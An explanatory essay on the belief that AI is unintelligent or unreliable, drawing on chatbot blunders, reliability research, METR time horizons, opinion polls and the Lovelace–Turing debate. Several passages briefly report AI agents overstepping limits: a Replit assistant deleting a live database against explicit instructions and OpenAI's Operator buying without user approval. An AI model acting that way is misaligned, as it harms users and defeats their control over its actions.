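# Why many people expect artificial intelligence to be unintelligent or unreliable

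## What the expectation says, and the distinctions needed to test it

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be unintelligent, unreliable or both. They accept that computer programs now write essays and hold conversations, but they see the results as a clumsy imitation of thought, full of silly mistakes, and expect the next few generations of systems to be much the same. Warnings about powerful and dangerous AI then seem misplaced to them, because a machine that gets simple things wrong seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The expectation is partly an attitude to today's products and partly a prediction that events can prove right or wrong.

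In *Relax, humans! Here’s why I find ChatGPT reassuringly stupid*, the technology journalist Jonathan Margolis describes how a dull football match led him to this expectation. He asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how many blades of grass there are on a pitch, and it answered 140 billion. Five rival products gave figures from about 250 million (Perplexity) to between 3 and 5 billion (Claude). When he tried ChatGPT again, it gave a range that started at 150 million. Margolis then used a turf supplier's figure of up to 200,000 blades per square metre to calculate a total of 1.4 to 2.1 billion. He wrote that he would remain unconvinced by a much-discussed book's prediction of human extinction from superintelligent AI until the technology gave consistent answers about the grass.

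The evidence in his story is more mixed than his conclusion. By his own reckoning, DeepSeek's answer of 2 billion was right, Google's range included the right answer, and Grok's 1.3 billion was close. The episode mostly shows that ChatGPT gave two answers to the same question, one hundreds of times larger than the other. This inconsistency is a defect, but it is different from being unable to do the calculation.

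Other people have taken the same comfort from chatbots' mistakes on easier questions. Chatbots were for a time notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", and Public Pressure's *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, a page on a small website, invites readers to take such slips as "a sign that we're still in control". A later question asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is obviously to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* recounts that people tried the question on one chatbot after another, and the chatbots frequently advised walking.

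### Four claims in one

The inference from a bad answer about a car wash to "AI is not dangerous" depends on at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Present systems are not intelligent.
2. They make mistakes that nobody can predict.
3. They will improve slowly.
4. Any harm will therefore come from blunders, or there will be no serious harm at all.

These don't have to go together. A pocket calculator is not intelligent but rarely makes mistakes, and most people have met a brilliant colleague who makes them often. Someone who finds today's chatbots unintelligent may still expect intelligent ones in five years, so the car wash example would not reassure them about future chatbots.

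Published opinions vary in the same way. *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (Random Lengths News, 2026) argues that AI "is not intelligent at all", and that this is alarming because companies have handed consequential decisions to programs that do not understand them. Researchers who study AI's mistakes do not necessarily think the systems are stupid. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calls the abilities of current systems impressive and disputes only how fast influential forecasters expect them to improve, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show slower progress on real research work.

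People can doubt that machines will take over without having a low opinion of the machines. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the takeover story but accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, and expresses the hope that the same systems would help to design vaccines. Both tasks would require a capable system. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* comes closest to attributing harm to blunders alone. It says the leading models are very good at writing, coding and mathematics, but predicts that the technology will disappoint, and its main concern is incomplete systems that pursue narrow objectives.

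The claim about intelligence is the hardest of the four to test as it stands. Random Lengths News reasonably complains that nobody agrees on what intelligence is, and uses this to cast doubt on the industry's ambitions. But if the word has no agreed meaning, showing that a system is "not intelligent at all" is no easier than showing that it is "intelligent". The dispute becomes testable when it is about which tasks a system can do and how often it does them when asked.

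### Capability and reliability

The chatbots in these stories run on language models, which are programs that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In one case that Random Lengths News describes, a con artist claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. When his victims checked with a search engine, its AI confirmed the story because he had spread it across the internet. Other hallucinations, such as invented legal citations, have no source.

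An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or browsing, over many steps. Its errors can change things in the world. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without waiting for the user's approval.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmark scores are average success rates, which don't separate capability from reliability. Capability is the best a system can do on a given kind of task. Reliability is how consistently it performs at that level across repeated tries and small changes in the task.

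The car wash question separates them. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested it on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twenty times under each of six sets of instructions. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. An instruction to spell out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding raised the success rate to 85%. When the instructions also included facts about the user and the car and a description of the model's role, all twenty answers were correct. Jo worked alone and ran only twenty tries per set, so the intermediate figures are rough, but the difference between none correct and all correct is far too large to be luck. The model therefore had the capability, but people who typed the question in the ordinary way did not benefit from it.

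*The Model Says Walk* (2026) suggests why. The researchers measured how much more probability a model assigned to "walk" than to "drive", then varied parts of the question. Six of seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the car wash question. Hiding or contradicting the distance shifted every model towards driving, while changes to the goal, which makes the car necessary, had smaller effects in no consistent direction. People usually associate short distances with walking in their writing, and that association apparently outweighed the rest of the question.

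*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of twelve models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. The researchers kept questions that had made a model fail, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. The more useful finding is that models often showed the missing common sense when asked for it without the distracting numbers.

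Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from the share of successes, p, and averaging the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents with the same average success rate of 50% can therefore differ in consistency. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time and never solves the others scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but not the second, because the second is equally likely to succeed on all of them.

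By this measure, even a model that fails the bare car wash question twenty times out of twenty is perfectly consistent. It is weak in what Rabanser and colleagues call robustness, meaning stability when the wording or surroundings change. They also score predictability, which is whether a system's stated confidence matches its results, and safety, which covers only how often an agent breaks its rules and how bad the consequences are.

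Companies have begun to publish results from repeated attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure that its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. That figure can make the model seem less reliable on a single attempt than it is. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly would do about as well, because 0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.62. Whether 91% or 62% is the fair description depends on whether the user needs one correct answer or several in a row.

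### The time horizon

Much of the argument about the pace of improvement depends on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. The models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results and used it to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

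In simplified form, a model's success rate on a task that takes a skilled person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% success rate, the task must be shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/b). If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

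AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, starts from a typical statement of this kind, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take humans, and the model may finish much sooner. The statement is about tasks like those in METR's collection, so it doesn't imply that the model could do half of what an office worker does in an afternoon. A 50% success rate also doesn't have to mean an even chance on each task, as the two imaginary agents illustrate.

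How useful a 50% success rate is depends on how much effort it takes to check the results. A programmer who can run an agent ten times and test each result automatically may be quite happy with it. Someone who wants to hand over a job and not look at it again would find even 80% alarming. Both can read the same chart correctly and come away with opposite impressions of the technology.

As of late November 2026, the leading AI systems are very strong at tasks whose results a computer can check and weaker at work that calls for judgement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.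 Yet when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

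### Expectation, trust and sentiment

An expectation is a belief about what will happen. Trust is a willingness to rely on something, and sentiment is whether one likes it. People confuse the three in conversation, and most polls measure only trust and sentiment. Pollsters ask whether respondents would trust AI with some job, or whether it makes them excited or worried.

Opposite expectations can produce the same answer to a survey question about trust. One woman would not trust a chatbot with a medical question because she thinks it is stupid, while her neighbour would not trust it because he thinks it will soon be clever enough to manipulate him. Whether someone likes AI is no better a guide to what they expect of it, since a translator may detest AI because she expects it to do her work well.

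Complaining about AI's errors is different from predicting that they will continue. Rabanser and colleagues cite a worldwide study of more than 80,000 people by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which unreliability was the most common concern. This is good evidence about how people find the products they use, but many of the same people may expect the errors to become less common. To learn what someone expects, a survey has to ask a question about the future whose answer can later be checked, such as whether an AI system will have done a specified task by 2030.

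Surveys of that sort often compare several groups. "The public" is a sample of ordinary adults, usually from one country, which pollsters adjust to match the population in age, education and other traits. "Experts" are defined more loosely and, depending on the survey, may include academics who publish on machine learning, employees of AI companies, or economists and policy analysts who study AI. They know the field, but few have a track record as forecasters, and some earn their living from the technology. Superforecasters are people whose predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments were unusually accurate. Most of those tournaments dealt with politics and economics over fairly short periods, so it is unclear how far their skill carries over to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the US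 public.

Reports of these surveys usually give the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people expect some achievement in 2030, 2032, 2040, 2060 and 2150, the median is 2040, while the average is 2062 because the one very late answer raises it. In many surveys, each respondent gives the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2040 then means that the middle respondent sees an even chance of it happening by 2040. The same respondent may well see a one in ten chance of it happening within a few years.

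## What surveys find about the public's view of AI's intelligence and reliability

The large American polls mostly measure trust and sentiment, so there is good evidence on how many people think AI is unreliable or dangerous, but only indirect evidence on how many think it is unintelligent or expect it to improve slowly.

### Trust in AI's answers

Most Americans doubt the information AI gives them. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026, asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. Of those surveyed, 27% answered "hardly ever", 49% "only some of the time", 18% most of the time and 3% almost all of the time. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points.

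These figures had hardly changed in a year. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 24% of adults hardly ever trusted AI's information, 51% trusted it some of the time, 18% most of the time and 4% almost all of the time. Over the same year, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Since 51% of the March sample did research with AI and 76% trusted it only sometimes or hardly ever, at least 27% did both. People often consult a source they half trust and then check the parts that matter, so the gap between use and trust isn't necessarily a contradiction, although Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called it one.

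The question is flawed because "information generated by AI" is too broad. Someone thinking of ChatGPT's invented facts and someone thinking of fake videos on social media would both answer "hardly ever", though a convincing fake video is evidence of a capable system. In the same poll, 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked more specific questions about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or music) in an online survey of 2,519 US adults between 7 and 16 October 2025. In the survey, 49% agreed that these systems can produce reliable content, and 26% disagreed. Far fewer thought the systems could distinguish true from false (26%) or make the right decisions without human supervision (22%). At least 23% of the sample therefore agreed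 that generative AI can produce reliable content but did not agree that it can distinguish true from false. These views are compatible, since a system can often be right and still be unable to detect its own errors.

The respondents also knew a fair amount about hallucinations. More than half (53%) had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from AI might be wrong. The second statement is easy to agree with, because a definitive answer from a doctor or an encyclopedia might be wrong too.

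Two other statements in the survey come closer to the claim that nobody can predict AI's mistakes. Only 18% agreed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt, the user's instruction, is well written, while 51% disagreed. Only 15% agreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, and 49% disagreed. So about half of the public doesn't believe careful use is enough to prevent errors. Roughly a third neither agreed nor disagreed with each statement, and many of them may never have thought about it.

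Evidence that AI is accurate may not remove the distrust. The March Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone and 14% on a human alone, while 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, another computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of distrust. But wanting both is also sensible if the human and the machine make different mistakes, which the question didn't rule out.

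Most Americans don't expect AI to make public information more accurate either. For its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026 and asked how AI would affect the accuracy of online news and information over the next ten years. 51% expected a negative impact and 12% a positive one. Even among heavy users of AI, 49% expected a negative impact. As with the question about trust, this may be because AI makes mistakes or because it helps people deceive each other.

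### Whether people think AI is intelligent

Pew Research Center came close to asking about intelligence directly when it asked whether AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years. In *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 40% of US adults expected that it would. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, along with 1,013 AI experts who had written for or presented at conferences in the field. The experts had lower expectations than the public, and about half of them (48%) thought independent thought unlikely.

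An AI could think independently and still think badly, and the same people had a low opinion of AI's usefulness. Only 17% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make humans more productive, compared with 74% of the experts. 63% of the public said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them, and 13% said they would at some point. Some of the 63% may want to make their own decisions however good AI gets.

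Questions about jobs indirectly measure how competent people expect AI to be, because a machine usually has to do a job tolerably well before it can replace a worker. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% said that advances in AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Yet 69% of workers were not so concerned or not concerned at all that AI would make their own job obsolete. This may be because people are more aware of the difficult parts of their own work than of other people's.

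Whether the public expects less of AI than experts do depends on the occupation. Pew Research Center found that 33% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts. The gap for lawyers was smaller but in the same direction. For teachers, more of the public than experts expected fewer jobs (43% compared with 31%).

Many people also expect AI to help with difficult intellectual work, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief that AI is stupid. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries over the next ten years, and 16% expected a negative one. Of the 13 areas of life the centre asked about across its spring and summer surveys, this was the only one in which optimists outnumbered pessimists.

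*The Economist* and the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,604 adult citizens between 29 May and 1 June 2026. Weimer (2026) reports in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* that three-quarters considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions, although a majority agreed that it would unlock new possibilities and alleviate suffering. Respondents seem to have had several abilities in mind, and to expect AI to have some but not others.

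In a one-question poll dated 21 November, *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), YouGov asked whether AI will solve mathematical problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The question names a task and a human standard but no deadline, so someone who expects this next year and someone who expects it in 2100 would both answer yes. When researchers ask for dates and quantities, the public usually expects slower progress than experts do, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field.

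### The pace of development

Few Americans say that AI has developed more slowly than they expected. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% said it had developed faster than they expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The answers varied little by party or education, though more women (56%) than men (45%) said faster.

However, this question is about the past, and someone surprised by ChatGPT may still think the technology has now reached its limits. The 38% who said "about as fast" are also hard to interpret, because the pollsters didn't ask what they had expected. Still, if much of the public found AI disappointing, more than 8% would probably have said that progress was slower than they had expected.

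Polls more often ask whether AI is moving too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 October, covers a poll by the agency and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% of Americans called AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63%, 19% and 2% on a similar question asked between 17 and 23 February, with 16% not sure. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said "too fast" in an *Economist*/YouGov poll from May.

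Almost everyone in the October poll chose one of the three opinions, whereas one in six people in Pew's poll said they were not sure. The share saying "too fast" was almost the same in both, but the other two answers were less common in Pew's poll, so some of the people who call the pace "about right" may have no firm opinion. The polls were also eight months apart and used different samples, which could account for part of the difference.

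None of this shows how fast people expect AI to improve. "Too fast" is a judgement about whether the pace is good, and someone who thinks AI is useless could give that answer because companies are putting it into products before it works. Conversely, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque who took part in the October poll, told the reporters that she expected AI to keep progressing and that the speed didn't really bother her.

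### Danger

Large majorities say AI worries them, but how large depends heavily on the question. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The table compares this result with three others.

| Poll | Question, in brief | Sees danger | Sees little or none |
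|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | How concerned are you about AI? | 80% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% | 25% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | How risky will AI be for society? | 49% | 14% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | How likely is AI to cause major harm to humans within 20 years? | 35% | 18% |

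Some of the differences come from the middle answers. The 49% from Eom and colleagues leaves out the 37% who called AI "somewhat risky" for society, and including them would raise it to 86%. Quinnipiac gave people no neutral answer and counted "somewhat concerned" as concern. People will also say they are concerned about something much more readily than they will say it is likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might reasonably be very concerned about it.

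The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* shows how much a question's wording matters. The New Hampshire local news site carries ABC News's account of an October 2026 poll by ABC, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos. Respondents rated a list of possible consequences of AI's growth, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, less than half of the 73% who expressed concern about human survival a few weeks earlier. The stronger wording is a more likely explanation than such a large change of opinion in so short a time.

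In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That answer reflects beliefs about AI's capability as well as its danger, because breaking into a secure system takes skill. Fewer saw a high risk of job losses (65%) or of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%).

The September Quinnipiac University Poll also asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. About half (52%) chose humans, and 33% chose AI agents. People who feared both had to choose one, so the 33% doesn't measure how many people fear autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, describes worry about each separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that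 people would use the models to harm others.

The Quinnipiac question did not offer mistakes by AI as a choice. Neither answer fits the view of someone who expects AI to cause harm by giving bad medical advice or deleting the wrong files, since in those cases no one means any harm and the system is not pursuing a plan of its own. The 52% who chose human misuse may include some people with this view. The result therefore doesn't show how many Americans believe that harm from AI will come mainly from its mistakes.

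The focus on human misuse fits with the public's distrust of the industry. In September, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not so much, and 24% had some or a lot. People can distrust these leaders whatever they think of the technology. A critic may think the leaders are selling a defective product, or that they are building something powerful and can't be relied on to control it.

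### Other countries

Low trust combined with high worry is more typical of North America and Europe than of the world as a whole. In a survey cited by Stanford HAI, Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. AI products and services made 52% of respondents nervous, but 59% thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous about AI.

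When asked about their own jobs, though, people in the 30 countries were about as unworried as American workers. Only 11% thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and 56% thought it not likely.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found much more trust than the American polls had. Among employees, 53% said they trusted AI for work. In most North American and European countries, the figure was between 40% and 48%. Trust was much higher in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where more than 80% of employees used AI regularly at work.

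The comparison with the 21% of Americans who trust AI's information most or almost all of the time is loose, because the Melbourne researchers asked employees whether they relied on AI's output to inform decisions and felt comfortable giving it the information it needed. A person can do both and still check all of its output. The survey was also online, and its respondents in Nigeria, for example, were more urban and better educated than the country's population. The researchers report that the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education.

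### Whether the same people hold both views

Most Americans both doubt what AI tells them and worry about it. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,397 people, 76% trusted AI's information only sometimes or hardly ever, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. The poll doesn't break down the answers about trust by level of concern, but the two percentages add up to 156%, so at least 56% of respondents must have given both answers.

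"Concerned about AI" is a broad phrase, and some of these people may be concerned because AI makes mistakes. Eom and colleagues used narrower questions in their survey. In that sample, 48% disagreed that generative AI can tell true from false, and 49% rated AI in the upper two categories of risk to society. From these percentages alone, the share of respondents who gave both answers could be anywhere from zero to nearly half.

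The results limit how many people can believe that AI is foolish and therefore not dangerous. Anyone who believes this should appear in the last column of the table, where the shares run from 14% to 25%. The true figure is probably lower, because some people see little danger for other reasons. They may think that AI is very capable but that its makers or governments will keep it under control.

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are, but not because they have a different opinion of its accuracy. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, Republicans and Democrats distrusted AI's information about equally (77% and 79%), but 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, compared with 49% of Democrats. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap, with 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats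 considering AI's risks very serious.

Comparing people by how much they say they know about AI gives some support to the idea that those with a low opinion of it worry about it less. Among people who said they knew hardly anything about AI, 44% hardly ever trusted its information, and 26% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Among those who said they knew a good amount, the figures were 20% and 15%. The first group was only about a fifth of the sample and included many older people, so their lower concern may have little to do with their opinion of AI's abilities.

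The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the opposite pattern when it compared people by how much they used AI. Non-users were less likely than heavy users to expect AI to help and more likely to expect harm. In the spring, 31% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to benefit medical research, compared with 72% of heavy users. In the summer, 54% of non-users expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users.

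## The belief that machines only follow instructions

One argument against AI being intelligent is older than the electronic computer. The argument is that a machine does only what people tell it to do, so any intelligence in its results belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. In its original form, the argument also suggests that machines are extremely reliable, which is almost the opposite of what people now say about chatbots.

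### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

The classic statement of the argument is Ada Lovelace's description of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but nobody ever finished building. The engine would have read its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace, also an English mathematician, translated a French article about the design by the Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea and added seven notes of her own. In Note G, the last of her *Notes by the Translator* (1843), she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

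Lovelace meant this as a warning against exaggeration. She begins Note G by observing that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it when they discover their mistake. She thought highly of the engine, and suggested in an earlier note that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form. In the rest of the passage in Note G, which Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reprints, she predicts that preparing mathematics for the engine would throw new light on the mathematics.

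Ada Lovelace's sentence about orders can mean that a computer can do only what we know how to instruct it to do, or that it can do everything we know how to instruct it to do. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar by a modern defender of her view, makes both points. It denies that computers think, and argues that they keep performing feats that look like thinking because people can write very clever instructions for them to carry out.

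One weakness of this defence is that no achievement could count against it. If a computer proved a theorem that every mathematician had failed to prove, defenders could give the same explanation. The defence also stretches the meaning of "know how". Lovelace's main example was a table of steps for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics. Anyone who wrote such a table had to know how to calculate them. But engineers can train a language model to translate Finnish without knowing any Finnish. They know how to make a computer adjust billions of numbers until its predictions of text improve, and this process produces the ability to translate.

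A student who learns Finnish from books has a skill of her own, even though other people wrote the books. A defender of Lovelace could argue that a machine's intelligence is still human because its skill comes from training text that people wrote, but would then also have to say that the student has no skill of her own.

### Turing's replies

The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the original question was too vague and that it would be absurd to settle the meaning of "think" with something like a Gallup poll.

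Turing first replied that Lovelace had good reason to be cautious about the machines she knew of, but that this didn't rule out a machine that could think for itself. The Analytical Engine was also, in principle, a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that could think for itself, if such a machine were possible.

Turing considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't simply grown from what others had taught them. He answered the related claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He admitted that a critic could still say the surprise came from Turing's mind and the machine deserved no credit for it.

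Another part of the paper has a better example. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to a number they had not tried. The program was not intelligent, but it shows that a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still be unpredictable to anyone who sees only its behaviour.

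Turing's most far-reaching reply was to propose building a simple machine and educating it like a child. The teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside it, and Turing thought it strange to say that such a machine could do only what we know how to order it to do. He also expected learning to make the machine less reliable. He wrote that a learned process does not produce a completely certain result, because if it did, the machine could not unlearn it.

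Another group of objections has the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X". Turing called these "Arguments from Various Disabilities", and his examples of X included having a sense of humour, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people made these objections because they generalised from the machines they had seen, each of which was useful for only one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

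Generalising from familiar machines can be reasonable. Someone who has owned five unreliable printers has good reason to expect problems with a sixth. But experience with familiar machines is much weaker evidence about a new machine that works on a different principle, as a language model does compared with a spreadsheet.

One supposed disability of machines, which now looks odd, was that they could never make mistakes. People told Turing that the judge in his test could therefore recognise the machine by its perfect arithmetic. He replied that a machine designed for the test would make deliberate mistakes, and that the objection confused errors of functioning with errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion is a false statement in the machine's output. A machine in perfect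 working order can produce one, and sometimes will if it generalises from limited observations.

Most of the chatbot mistakes people laugh at are errors of conclusion. ChatGPT told Margolis that a football pitch has 140 billion blades of grass, but there is no reason to think any hardware had failed. "Computers don't make mistakes" and "AI makes mistakes all the time" can both be roughly true, because the first is about functioning and the second is about conclusions.

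A false answer from an AI is better described as a wrong guess by a machine that is working normally than as a malfunction, and the same method may produce good answers to much harder questions. But people who are used to calculators may see the false answer as a malfunction, and a machine that malfunctions on easy questions seems badly made.

The word "instructions" has also become ambiguous. Lovelace meant the program, but people now give chatbots instructions in ordinary English. A computer can run its program perfectly while the chatbot ignores what the user typed, as when the Replit assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

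### Creativity and know-how

Lovelace's objection assumes that people cannot put originality into a machine. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky questioned this in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. He suggested that great creativity might begin with small accidents of childhood, such as a child at play becoming interested in how to learn better. Each improvement in learning would make further improvements easier, so a small early difference could grow very large. If he was right, creative people don't need a special ingredient that machines lack. But this is a conjecture about children, and it doesn't show that anyone can build a machine that develops the same way.

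In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence mostly doesn't consist of following rules. A skilled driver responds to the whole situation on the road, relying on practice, on having a body and on a sense of what matters. Dreyfus thought nobody could write all of this down as explicit rules for a computer.

His criticism was serious for the AI of his time, because researchers were trying to write knowledge into programs by hand, and common sense proved very difficult to write down. It is less clear how well the criticism applies to language models, which learn from examples instead of handwritten rules about things like when to take the car. His point about bodies still applies, because a language model has no physical experience of things like having a dirty car. But researchers have to test a system to find out which questions it can't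 answer without that experience. Present-day critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus rely more on technical arguments about how language models work.

### The obedient servant and the thinking machine

Robert S. Lee surveyed American attitudes to computers in 1963, when few people had ever used one. In 1970 he reported two separate attitudes, one that the computer was a beneficial tool and the other that it was an "awesome thinking machine". A person could hold both, and be pleased that a computer calculated the payroll but find it uncanny that a machine could think.

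The press may have encouraged the second attitude. In a 1993 study, C. Dianne Martin found that journalists had often described early computers as giant brains and exaggerated their abilities. Those stories would have given readers little reason to think computers were stupid.

A writer in a 1977 anthology from the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing attacked "the stupid computer myth", the belief that a computer is an obedient slave that can do only what it is told. The writer thought this myth was even more persistent and damaging than the myth that computers only do arithmetic, and preferred to call computers general-purpose symbol-manipulating machines because they spend much of their time comparing, choosing and moving symbols. The attack shows that the belief was familiar in 1977, but not how many people held it.

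Surveys from the period mostly measured hopes and fears. Ahl (1976) reported in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 1* that most people were "remarkably optimistic" about the benefits of computers in areas such as education. A few years later, many Australians told researchers that computers might take their jobs, dehumanise society and control their lives. The surveys covered different countries, so opinion may not have changed much over time. Little can be inferred from the answers about how intelligent people thought computers were, since a machine doesn't need much intelligence to take someone's job.

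### How people think chatbots work

Many Americans still believe that programmers tell AI what to do step by step. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the data they released. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 39% knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text. A third believed that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and another 23% believed that people had typed in the answers to millions of questions. Older people were more likely to believe that programmers had written rules.

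The table shows what respondents to the same survey believed a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. The last column, which is not from the survey, shows the kind of mistakes each belief would lead someone to expect.

| What the chatbot is doing | Share of adults | Mistakes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Missing or outdated entries |
| Guessing which words should come next | 28% | Convincing falsehoods |
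| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Stock answers that miss the point |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes | 6% | Ordinary human mistakes |

The second answer is correct. People choosing at random among the four would have picked it 25% of the time, so the public did only slightly better than chance. Experience with chatbots didn't help, since 27% of regular users chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database.

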